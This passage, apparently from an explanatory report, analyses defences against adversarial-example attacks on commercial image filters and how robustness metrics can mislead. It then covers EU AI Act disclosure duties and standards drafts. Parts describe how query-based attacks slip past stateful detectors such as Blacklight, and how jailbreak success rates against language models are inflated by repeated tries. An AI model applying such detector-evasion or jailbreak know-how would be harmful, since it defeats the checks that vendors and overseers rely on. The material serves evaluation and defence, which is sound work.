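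Whether this deters anyone depends on how many pictures the attacker needs. Suppose each new picture uses up 12 accounts at $2 each, for a total of $24. A spammer who needs many pictures and earns 50 cents from each would lose money, but $24 would matter little to a fraudster who needs only one success and expects $1,000 from it. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same picture, the attacker also pays for the search only once and can post the result many times, until the vendor changes the model or blocks that picture.

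### Rate limits, identity checks, delays and human review

A **rate limit** works against long attacks. If each account were limited to 100 images a day, the average successful HopSkipJump attack on Blacklight would take 276 days with one account, or about ten days with 28. A 20-query attack would still finish on the first day. Liu and colleagues kept their request rate low in the commercial tests, and their attacks still worked. The limit would hardly affect someone posting holiday pictures, but a business with a million images to label would find the service useless, so the vendor would need a way to approve large customers.

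**Identity checks** make it harder to escape bans and rate limits by opening new accounts. Amazon charges $0.015 for a check that uses a short selfie video to confirm that a real person is present, or $13,750 for a million checks in a month. To stop one person from opening 20 accounts, the vendor would also have to compare each new face with those of existing users, which means storing everyone's face data. Some honest people would refuse or fail the check. Fraudsters can also attack the check itself, as ID.me's experience shows. An attacker who can finish the attack on one account needs to pass the check only once.

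**Delayed answers** slow down attacks in which each query depends on the previous answer. If a filter took an hour to decide, RayS would need about two weeks for the 328 queries in the ImageNet test above. HopSkipJump would lose less time per query because it can send all the samples for one estimate together. But an attacker can work on many pictures at once, so a delay postpones the first success without much reducing the number of successes per month. Honest users would also wait an hour, which might be acceptable for a marketplace listing but not for unlocking a phone. A vendor could limit this harm by delaying answers only for accounts with several recent rejections.

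**Human review** can catch an altered picture that the model misses if a person can see what is wrong with it, as they could with the pictures that got past the commercial detector. A reviewer would help much less with malware, or with a face check in which two people look alike.

Reviewers who look only at rejected uploads will never see a successful adversarial example, because the filter has accepted it. Checking a random 1% of accepted uploads would catch about 1% of the successes, and on a platform with a million uploads a day it would take 10,000 daily reviews. Reviewing accepted uploads from accounts with many recent rejections would make better use of the same staff. Amazon Augmented AI charges for human review by the image, and outside review companies set their own rates. Human review also reduces users' privacy, since strangers may look at their pictures.

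### Transfer attacks and compression

None of these measures makes a transfer attack expensive, because the attacker searches for an adversarial image on a substitute model and sends the service only the finished image. Debenedetti and colleagues call such attacks perfectly stealthy but note that the attacks have limited success rates.

A low success rate may be enough for an attacker. If each finished picture had an independent 20% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried seven would have a 79% chance of at least one success. Even seven failures would lead only to a one-day restriction under Facebook's 2023 rules. Building a good substitute model can be harder, because an attacker who trains one on the service's answers has to upload examples of forbidden content to get them labelled, and those uploads get flagged like any others.

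Compressing images can disrupt transfer attacks and adds almost no work, since many websites already compress uploads. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of cats until a classifier labelled them "dog", then saved them as JPEGs. They counted a picture as surviving compression if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05.

| Attack | Survived compression | Lost less than 0.3 in confidence |
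|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% |

ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, smooths its changes, which probably explains why JPEG compression removes less of their effect. It also stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so even a small drop in confidence can undo the result. An attacker could continue to a higher confidence before uploading. All four attacks used scores, and the researchers tested them on only one classifier, so the figures are weak evidence of how many label-only or transfer attacks would survive compression.

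Compression gives much less protection against an attacker who searches by querying the live service. If the service compresses every upload before classifying it, each answer reflects the effect of compression, and the attacker keeps only changes that survive it. An attacker using a substitute model can also add compression to that model.

### What do real attackers do?

Researchers have found little sign that criminals use optimised attacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied the gap between research and practice with people from industry and could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the same conclusion about attacks on network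 intrusion detectors. The 2026 paper describes blind changes, which need no queries or knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack.

Published lists of real incidents can be misleading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from a collection kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Some were academic demonstrations, including attacks on working commercial systems, and the paper questions who would want to carry them out for real. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

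Cruder methods often make more sense for criminals. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that criminals have to get past a whole system, not just one model, and don't have to keep their changes invisible. The ID.me fraud and the altered phishing pages described in the first section fit this pattern.

Attackers may still search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they might use fuzzing, trying many random changes and keeping the ones that work best. The Boundary Attack does much the same thing with labels alone. A criminal who keeps editing a banned picture until it gets through is running a simple decision-based attack, and an outsider would probably never hear about it.

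The evidence may also go out of date quickly. For most criminals, the main obstacle was probably the expertise needed to run an attack, since the queries cost so little. The AutoAdvExBench tests showed that AI agents can now supply some of that expertise for a few dollars.

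## Which numbers describe robustness, and how can they mislead?

Any estimate of the resources an attack requires depends on success rates and query counts, and testers calculate both in several ways. Eight measures are in common use. In this table, an attack succeeds on an input if it finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, ε.

| Measure | Definition | What a buyer can learn from it |
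|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at a fixed budget | Share of all test inputs that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack limited to ε | How often the model is right under that attack |
| Success curve | For each number of queries q, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds within q queries | How much an attacker gains from more queries |
| Median perturbation at a fixed query count | The middle value, across attacked inputs, of the smallest successful change found after Q queries | How large a change a typical input needs |
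| Queries to first success | Queries sent for one input, up to and including the first that succeeds | How long one attack takes |
| Certified accuracy at radius r | Share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and certifies to at least r | How often a right answer is guaranteed |
| Detection rate | Share of attacks, or of attack queries, that a detector flags | How much of an attack the vendor will notice |
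| False positive rate | Share of honest queries that a detector flags | How many honest customers will suffer |
| Queries before detection | Queries that an attack sends before the first flag | How much an attacker can learn before the vendor reacts |

### Robust accuracy at a fixed budget

A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested RSE, a defence that adds randomness, on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. RSE kept 79.7% accuracy under one score-based attack, 48.6% under another and 23.5% under an attack with full access to the model. Even AutoAttack, the usual minimum test, can overstate robustness. An ImageNet model with 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 15.5% under a larger set of attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026).

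Robust accuracy also mixes ordinary errors with errors that the attacker caused. Suppose one model labels 60% of clean images correctly and resists every attack on them, while another labels 95% correctly but loses 35 percentage points under attack. Both have a robust accuracy of 60%. The attack success rate is 0% for the first model and 37% for the second, which distinguishes them but makes the first look perfect even though it mislabels 40% of clean images.

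Ranking models at a single budget can also be misleading. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A model trained against L-infinity changes kept 70.3% accuracy, and one trained against three norms at once kept 58.9%, but at larger budgets the order reversed. They also recalculated the AutoAttack ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten L2 budgets, and 17 moved by at least five places.

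### The success curve

*Back in Black* (2021) points out that papers define a successful attack differently. Some require only a wrong label, while others also limit the number of queries, the size of the change or both. Without a limit on the size of the change, a working attack succeeds on every input, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting the median or mean size of the change instead of the success rate.

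With both limits fixed, a tester can plot an attack's success rate against the number of queries. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) does this up to 5,000 queries. The full curve matters because the ranking of attacks can change as the number of queries grows. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, within 100 queries, an attack called Bounce, started from random noise, succeeded on 16% of images and another, TtBA, on 7.5%. Within 5,000 queries, Bounce had reached 19% and TtBA 67.5%.

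A flat success-rate curve can also mislead, because it may reflect the limits of the attack rather than the strength of the model. Bounce got stuck, and its success rate barely rose after 200 queries. It failed on four-fifths of the images, but DPAttack succeeded on all of them within 3,000 queries.

Query counts are also the wrong measure for a transfer attack, because most of its computation runs on the attacker's own computer. Suya and colleagues found that some transfer attacks did better when every attack got the same running time instead of the same number of steps. They also gave an earlier attack the same substitute models that a newer attack had used, which overturned one paper's claim that the newer attack was better.

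### Median perturbation

A median doesn't show how widely the other values are spread. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, one full-access attack needed a median L-infinity change of 0.018 against RSE and 0.016 against a defence called Convex. By that measure, RSE was slightly more robust. But at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, Convex kept 34.3% accuracy and RSE only 23.5%, because more images needed a change larger than that against Convex.

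Convex also mislabelled about a third of the unaltered images. If the testers recorded a distance of zero for those images, they lowered Convex's median distance, so a median needs a note on which images it includes.

For a query attack, the median perturbation size also depends on how many queries the tester allows. In the HopSkipJump paper's ImageNet test, the median after 1,000 queries was more than ten times the median after 20,000, so a vendor that quoted the first figure without the query count would make the same model look that much more robust.

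### Averages that leave out the failures

Most papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only. This can make a stronger attack look worse, because it also succeeds on hard images that take many queries. Suppose two attacks each try the same ten images, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Two easy images | Eight hard images | Average over successes | Average with failures counted as 1,000 |
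|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 queries each | All fail | 50 | 810 |
| Strong | 20 queries each | 500 queries each | 404 | 404 |

The strong attack is better on every image, yet its average query count over successful attacks is eight times as high. The average would also rise if a vendor weakened its model, because more attacks would succeed. The vendor could then report that attackers now needed more queries.

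This effect appears in Liu and colleagues' test with a limit of 5,000 queries. Bounce averaged 140 queries per success and DPAttack 180, but Bounce succeeded on 19% of images and DPAttack on 100%. If each failure counts as 5,000 queries, Bounce's average rises to about 4,080 and DPAttack's stays at 180. Liu and colleagues use this effect to explain cases where their attack seems to need more queries than a rival.

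*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports average query counts for score-based attacks in two ways: over successes only, and over all images with each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the limit. A stripped-down version of its attack succeeded on 25.6% of images, averaging 399 queries over successes and 7,542 over all images. A fuller version succeeded on 99.4%, and its averages were 1,010 and 1,064.

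Counting failures at the limit ranks the attacks correctly here, but the average depends on the limit. If the limit in the invented example had been 100,000 queries instead of 1,000, and the weak attack had failed just as often, its average would be 80,010. A failure at 1,000 queries shows only that the attack would have needed more than 1,000. The average with failures included equals the area above the success curve, up to the limit, so two very different curves can have the same average.

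Testers can avoid this by publishing the whole curve, with every attacked image in the denominator and every attack that hasn't succeeded by the limit counted as a failure. They can also safely report the median over all the images if more than half the attacks succeed. Otherwise, they can say only that the median exceeds the limit.

Raising the query limit may not help much. Huiying Li and colleagues found that most attacks that had not finished after 100,000 queries still had not finished after 200,000 or 300,000.

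Query counts can also omit some images. A decision-based attack must start from an image that the model mislabels, and *BlackboxBench* (2023) records query counts only for images on which the attack found such a starting point. The benchmark also finds that the query count depends mainly on where the original image lies relative to the model's decision boundary. A tester who happened to choose images near the boundary would get low query counts from almost any attack.

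### Certified accuracy

A table of certified results may describe several models. In the earlier smoothing results on ImageNet, the 79% clean accuracy and the 29% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 belong to different models, so a vendor that quoted them together would wrongly imply that one model achieved both.

A low certified accuracy can also make a model look less robust than it is, because the proof method may be too weak to certify an image even when no adversarial example exists nearby.

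### Detection rate and queries before detection

A detection rate can be the share of attacks detected or the share of queries flagged, and the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example from *Blacklight*, the per-account detector flagged six of an attack's 328 queries. Its detection rate was 100% per attack but 1.8% per query, and the attack still succeeded.

The rate also depends on the attacks in the test. Panebianco and colleagues trained four detectors, one for each of four score-based attacks, to recognise altered pictures by their frequency patterns. The detectors caught 91% of the pictures from Square Attack, 47% from SimBA-DCT, 26% from SimBA and 1% from ECLIPSE. The ECLIPSE detector still had 87% overall accuracy, because most of the test pictures were unaltered and it classified nearly all of those correctly.

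Like average queries per success, average queries before detection leaves out some attacks, in this case those the detector misses. Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight with a limit of 100 queries and counted an attack as failed once Blacklight flagged it. Blacklight caught the version of DPAttack with a fixed block size 78% of the time, after an average of about 16 queries. That average excludes the other 22% of attacks, which succeeded. Blacklight never caught the randomised version of DPAttack, so that version had no average to report.

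### False positives and base rates

As the Blacklight example showed, a false positive rate of 0.2% means 2,000 wrong rejections a day for a service with a million honest queries. Whether the vendor can trust a flag depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the detector catches 90% of attack queries:

| Attack queries per day | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
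| 100 | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 82% |

The detector is the same in both rows. With 100 attack queries a day, a vendor that banned every flagged account would mostly ban honest customers.

False flags also harm some customers more than others. If they were independent, a customer who sent one picture would have a 0.2% chance of a false flag, but one who sent 1,000 would have an 86% chance of at least one. In practice, they cluster on similar pictures, so a customer with a camera feed would probably fare much worse than one with varied pictures.

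### How much can 200 trials show?

Suppose a tester attacks 200 images and every attack fails. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be

(1 − p)^200

If the true success rate were about 1.5%, an attack would still fail in all of 200 trials about 5% of the time. A tester who sees no successes in 200 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5%, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 1.5%, attacks on 10,000 images would produce about 150 successes. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same upper limit, so a vendor would need about 3,000 trials without a success to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

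The uncertainty is wider when some attacks succeed. A measured rate of 50% in 200 trials could easily be seven points too high or too low. With 1,000 trials, the margin falls to about three points. *BlackboxBench* uses 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and found that the ranking of attacks stayed the same across five random draws.

These margins cover only the luck of the draw, for the attack that the tester used and images like the ones in the test.

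### Repeated attempts

An attacker's small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A vendor could therefore accurately report "99% of attempts blocked" for a system that most attackers would beat within 100 attempts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with harmful requests. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

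Two filters with the same average chance of passing a picture per attempt can give very different results when attempts are repeated. If every picture has a 1% chance of passing on each upload, about 63% of pictures will have passed at least once after 100 uploads each. If instead 1% of pictures always pass and the rest never do, the average chance is still 1%, but only 1% of pictures will have passed after 100 uploads each. A filter with fixed answers behaves like the second case when an attacker resends the same picture, and a filter with random answers is closer to the first.

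Chouldechova and colleagues found that making a language model's answers more random hardly changed the average success of a single try, except at the most random settings. But it spread small chances of success over more requests, so success over 49 tries rose sharply.

### Two filters and two buyers

Suppose two hypothetical image filters are tested with the same attack, images and perturbation budget. The hardened filter was trained on adversarial examples. About 30% of its images are easy to attack, and the attack almost never succeeds on the rest. The noisy filter adds randomness that slows the attack, but most of its images have adversarial examples within the budget.

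| Queries allowed | Attack success, hardened filter | Attack success, noisy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 25% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 90% |

An online marketplace that blocks suspicious sellers within about 100 uploads should choose the noisy filter, which lets through 10% of attacks instead of 25%. A company that installs the filter on tablets should choose the hardened one, because an attacker who owns a tablet can test pictures without limit.

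Any single headline number would mislead one of these buyers. The four success rates average 26% for the hardened filter and 37% for the noisy one, so the marketplace would choose the wrong product if it relied on that average. The tablet company would choose the wrong product if it relied on the median number of queries per success, which is below 20 for the hardened filter and 1,000 for the noisy one.

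Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make a similar argument about robustness in general, asking which part of a system's performance has to stay stable and against which changes. A test that counted every error equally would suit neither a child-safety filter, which can reject some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out, nor a shop, which may accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters.

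### The choice of norm and test inputs

The best model under one norm can be mediocre under another. Scionis and colleagues compared the whole accuracy curves of 20 CIFAR-10 models. The model that came first under L-infinity came 16th under L2 and 13th under L0, which counts how many values change. A model trained against L1 changes, which are limited by their sum, came third under L2 and 16th under L-infinity. A vendor that tested four norms and published only the best result could therefore mislead buyers even if that result was accurate.

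Test inputs can be just as misleading. Most image attacks in the literature use everyday photographs, and the results may not carry over to banned pictures or forged documents. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could give without breaking any reasonable policy. Only one of ten requests about political activities clearly called for a violation of OpenAI's rules. A high "attack success rate" on such requests mostly shows that the model answers ordinary questions.

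Somebody also has to decide whether an attack succeeded. For a content filter, the altered picture must still show the banned material, and a human or automatic judge may get this wrong. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes that the judge recognises × α) + (share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes × (1 − α))

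In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%.

### Testing the model or the whole service

A model is only one part of a service, so results for the model alone can overstate or understate the service's robustness. The service may be safer than the model because it compresses uploads, which removed much of the effect of most attacks in Panebianco and colleagues' tests, or because a detector or reviewer stops the attacker. Panebianco and colleagues also surveyed 127 people about whether altered pictures looked altered, because norms capture human perception poorly.

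The deployed service may also be less robust than the model was in testing. A vendor might test its model with a limit of 200 queries because each account has that limit, but an attacker who can open ten accounts can make 2,000 queries. If the vendor tests the model without the detector, then tests the detector separately on recorded attacks, it won't measure robustness against an attacker who changes tactics after each rejection.

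Separate results can't simply be multiplied, because they may not be independent. Suppose an attack fools a model on 90% of images and a detector catches 90% of attacks. If the two results were independent, 9% of attacks would succeed undetected. But the detector often misses the attacks that finish fastest, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and only a test of the complete service can measure it.

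### Proposals for a single score

Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER in 2018 as a robustness score that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It estimates how far an input is from the nearest adversarial example:

1. Pick many random points near the input and measure how steeply the model's scores change at each.
2. Use the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope anywhere nearby.
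3. Divide the gap between the top label's score and a rival's by that slope.

For the four-pixel classifier, this gives the same 0.025 as the Lipschitz certificate, but CLEVER estimates the slope from samples instead of proving a limit on it.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a model that rounds its inputs to fixed steps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so random samples miss the jumps and the CLEVER score makes the model look extremely robust. For the rounded version of the four-pixel classifier, the estimated distance would be infinite, although an L2 change of 0.0225 would still reach the boundary. Goodfellow adds that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell a robust model from a failed measurement.

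*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing slopes, and that its many random samples are likely to include points outside a small masked region. It acknowledges that layers that round their inputs need separate treatment. The reply makes CLEVER more useful to a developer who knows the model's internals, but the score is still not a guarantee, and a buyer who sees only labels can't calculate it.

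The Defense Optimality Index, a newer proposal from Scionis and colleagues, summarises the whole accuracy curve. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most robust tested model for each image. A score of 100% would mean that no other tested model did better on any image.

This avoids choosing one perturbation budget, but it treats all budgets in the range as equally important. The two CIFAR-10 models with crossing L2 curves score 59.5% and 60.4%, although they are 11 points apart at a budget of 0.5. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area can't show where on the curve a model is strong, and that the index depends on which models are in the group. Their attacks all use gradients, so a model with gradient masking could get a score that overstates its robustness.

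The index also leaves out the number of queries. It would probably rank the hardened filter above the noisy one, which is correct for the tablet company but not for the marketplace.

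## What must vendors disclose about robustness, and what do they publish?

A buyer can compare these numbers only if vendors disclose them. The European Union's AI Act will require vendors of some AI systems to tell customers about the systems' robustness and cybersecurity. But the Act does not specify an attack, perturbation budget or query budget, and the standards that should supply these details are unfinished.

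### Two articles with different demands

The Act places its main duties on the vendors of "high-risk" AI systems, which it calls providers. It calls an organisation that uses such a system a deployer. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, which reproduces the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, five paragraphs set out the duties:

1. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life.
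2. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
3. The vendor must declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.
4. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups.
5. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the vendor must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples.

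The only disclosure duty here concerns accuracy. The Act also treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, while its rules on robustness deal mainly with accidents. A vendor could therefore test a system on blurred and badly lit photographs and truthfully report on its robustness without testing it against any attacks.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, on information for deployers, goes further by requiring the instructions for use to give the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated" and which deployers can expect. The instructions must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level.

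Article 13 still leaves a gap, because it mentions metrics only for accuracy. Suppose the vendor of a face recognition system knows that a label-only attack succeeds on 40% of test images within 1,000 queries. On a narrow reading, the vendor could write "cybersecurity: high, tested against adversarial examples" and give a number only for accuracy. On a broader reading, the attack's success is a known circumstance that affects the expected level of cybersecurity, so the vendor must mention it.

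The broader reading seems more convincing, because Article 13 also requires the information to be complete, correct and clear, and the word "high" tells a customer little. But it gives vendors a reason to test with weak attacks, since strong attacks will reveal more weaknesses that they must disclose. The duty to resist attacks limits this incentive, because a vendor that never looked for adversarial examples would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate.

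The instructions must also explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs. A deployer could search those logs for long runs of similar queries, even if the vendor has no stateful detector.

### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

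| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation, this exemption covers later units of the same type and model if one unit was sold by then. Vendors and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

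This exemption suits ordinary product safety better than adversarial attacks, because a model that doesn't change can still become much easier to attack, as happened when the number of queries needed fell from more than 100,000 to a few dozen. A vendor might also hesitate to retrain an old model against a new attack if regulators could treat the retraining as a significant change.

### Which systems are high-risk?

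Besides biometric identification, Annex III covers certain uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. It doesn't list general image labelling, upload filtering or malware scanning. It also exempts identity checks that only confirm people are who they claim to be. So the Act's robustness rules probably don't cover most of the commercial systems that researchers have attacked with label-only methods.

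A labelling service could still come under the Act indirectly if another company built it into a high-risk system. Article 25 requires the supplier of such a component and the vendor of the finished system to agree in writing on the information the vendor needs. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council changed the Act so that a breach of this duty can lead to a fine. The vendor would therefore have a legal reason to ask its supplier for attack results.

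### Does the Act need a definition of robustness?

Article 15 does not define robustness or specify how much of it is "appropriate". Recital 75 comes closest to a definition. It describes technical robustness as resilience to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour caused by errors, faults, inconsistencies or unexpected situations, but gives no unit for measuring it.

Tamponi and colleagues criticise this vagueness because it lets vendors decide what to measure. CERRE, a European think tank, found a related problem with the rules on accuracy and transparency. Its *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) attributes this to the Act's broad scope, since the same few sentences must cover many techniques and very different uses.

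The best argument for the law's broad wording is that specific limits would not suit every system and could become outdated. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 would have been too lenient for a content filter and meaningless for a system that reads job applications. A fixed budget of 10,000 queries would have looked strict in 2018, but buyers would now learn little from it about attacks that finish in 20 queries.

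This is a good reason to leave the budgets out of the Act, but it doesn't explain why vendors may leave them out of their instructions. The Act could have let each vendor choose a suitable test and still required it to report the attack, the budgets and the result. As it stands, two vendors could comply and give customers information that nobody can compare.

### The robustness standard starts again

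Harmonised standards should fill some of these gaps. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, vendors that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

The committee in charge first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in one draft, prEN 18229-2. The Serbian standards institute's record of that draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), describes high-level requirements and a method for adapting them to particular applications. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had a final version, which would go to the Commission and then to public enquiry.

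The plan then changed. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed 18229-2 as a draft on transparency and included no draft on robustness among its major projects. In Germany's register of standards, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that a new project for Part 5, "Robustness", began on 4 August 2026, the same date as Part 4, "Accuracy".

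The committee may have split the old draft and kept much of its text, so the new project could move faster than its starting date suggests. The project has just under 16 months before the first group of high-risk systems must comply. The committee has recovered quickly from a setback before, although with a draft that was much further along. Its quality management draft failed a vote after an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but Portail Qualité lists the finished standard, EN 18286, as published by July.

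Image classifiers may also get their own standard. The committee is working on prEN 18281, which covers how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision systems. Its title doesn't mention robustness or attacks.

### The cybersecurity standard

prEN 18282, a draft from a separate working group on cybersecurity, is the most directly relevant to adversarial examples. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) supports Article 15's paragraph on attacks. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft to their members for enquiry in May 2026.

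The draft divides measures against adversarial examples into the five types that the Act names:

- **Prevent.** Adversarial training would be one example.
- **Detect.** The draft defines this as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, for example by monitoring the system's behaviour. Stateful detection fits that description.
- **Respond.** A service might suspend the attacker's account.
- **Resolve.** The vendor might retrain the model on the images that fooled it.
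- **Control.** These measures limit the consequences of attacks over time, as human review of accepted uploads can.

A chapter on testing covers how to choose relevant attacks, how to design the tests and what to assume the attacker knows. It also has headings for acceptance criteria, for events in a system's life that should trigger new tests, and for red-team testing, in which people act as attackers. A later chapter covers what the vendor must put in the instructions for use.

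These are the right subjects, but the section on adversarial testing is less than two pages long, and the acceptance criteria take up less than one page. The draft therefore probably leaves each vendor to set the perturbation budget, the query budget and the pass mark.

The standard's definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation", which would exclude a face mask or a heavily cropped phishing page. The broader term "model evasion" covers both, because it applies to any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A vendor that tested only small pixel changes would therefore cover only part of what the standard describes.

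The draft also lets vendors replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure and justify the choice in their technical documentation. Some flexibility is sensible because certified defences, for instance, don't yet exist for every kind of model. However, customers normally receive the instructions for use and not the technical documentation, so they may never learn that the vendor replaced a technique or why.

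Conformity will not mean that a system is safe from attack. CEN-CENELEC state in the introduction that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that the measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks. Checking what a vendor's claim of conformity means may also cost money, since DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German listing for the same draft, gives prices from €149.80.

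Vendors can also comply through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements. If a high-risk system meets the Act's essential requirements, authorities will treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only those that the product's declaration of conformity covers. A declaration that covered only ordinary software flaws would not meet the duty on adversarial examples.

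### What Spain advises in the meantime

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to robustness for vendors who can't wait for the standards. It is not legally binding, and the agency plans to revise it as the standards and the amended Act take effect. The guide recommends six steps:

1. Decide how robust the system needs to be, and choose metrics.
2. Plan experiments that could demonstrate this.
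3. Run them, and record the data and results.
4. Compare the results with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them across all the experiments and over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and return to an earlier step if it isn't.

The vendor should also document the minimum acceptable value for each metric. If the system can't meet these values, the vendor should provide a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down. The vendor should update the documentation with new results after every retraining or other relevant change. These updates matter for attacks because a success rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

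The guide's metrics are less useful. Its annex on robustness lists the F1 score, the area under the ROC curve, Cohen's kappa, the root mean squared error and similar statistics. All of these compare a model's answers with the correct ones. They can help measure robustness if the vendor computes them on attacked inputs, but on ordinary test data they measure only accuracy.

One of the guide's worked examples, about a system that helps police spot false crime reports, has a similar weakness. The tester picks equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces a random 5% of the words in each with words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and studies how the system's answers change.

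Random changes of this kind are a reasonable test for typing errors and unusual phrasing, but a poor one for attacks, because an attacker chooses the changes that do the most damage. For example, if a tester moves each pixel in the four-pixel classifier's input up or down by 0.02 at random, only one of the 16 possible patterns changes the label from "cat" to "dog".

The gap between the attacker's change and a random one grows with the size of the input. Suppose a classifier adds up all 150,528 numbers in a photograph, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every number changes by ε in the most harmful direction, the score moves by 150,528ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only √150,528 × ε, or about 388ε. The attacker's change moves the score about 388 times as far, although both changes have the same L-infinity norm.

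AESIA also distinguishes local from global robustness. A local property must hold for inputs close to particular ones. For example, a picture of a car should keep its label when rotated by five degrees. A global property must hold for every valid input. The guide recommends that vendors of high-risk systems verify both.

Some robustness properties can be proved for every possible input. A Lipschitz constant, for instance, limits how quickly a classifier's score can change anywhere. But no useful image classifier can guarantee that small changes to an image will never alter its label, because every classifier with more than one label has a decision boundary, and some possible images lie right next to it. A vendor that claimed global robustness would have to explain which property it had proved.

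The guide's weakest advice, on certification, is that vendors consider the Hippocratic License and RAIL as possible ways to establish guarantees of robustness. These are licences that restrict what people may do with software or a model. They contain no measurement of how a model behaves under attack, so a buyer shouldn't confuse them with a certified radius.

AESIA makes one proposal that goes well beyond the Act, which is that vendors of systems that continue to learn after release should keep a public database of lessons from failures. If vendors included successful attacks, outsiders could learn about weaknesses that instructions for use would reveal only to customers. The agency covers attacks mainly in a companion guide, the *Cybersecurity guideline*, which has a chapter on the main threats. This split follows the Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity, and it carries the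 same risk that a vendor will complete the robustness work without testing an attack.

### International standards and guides

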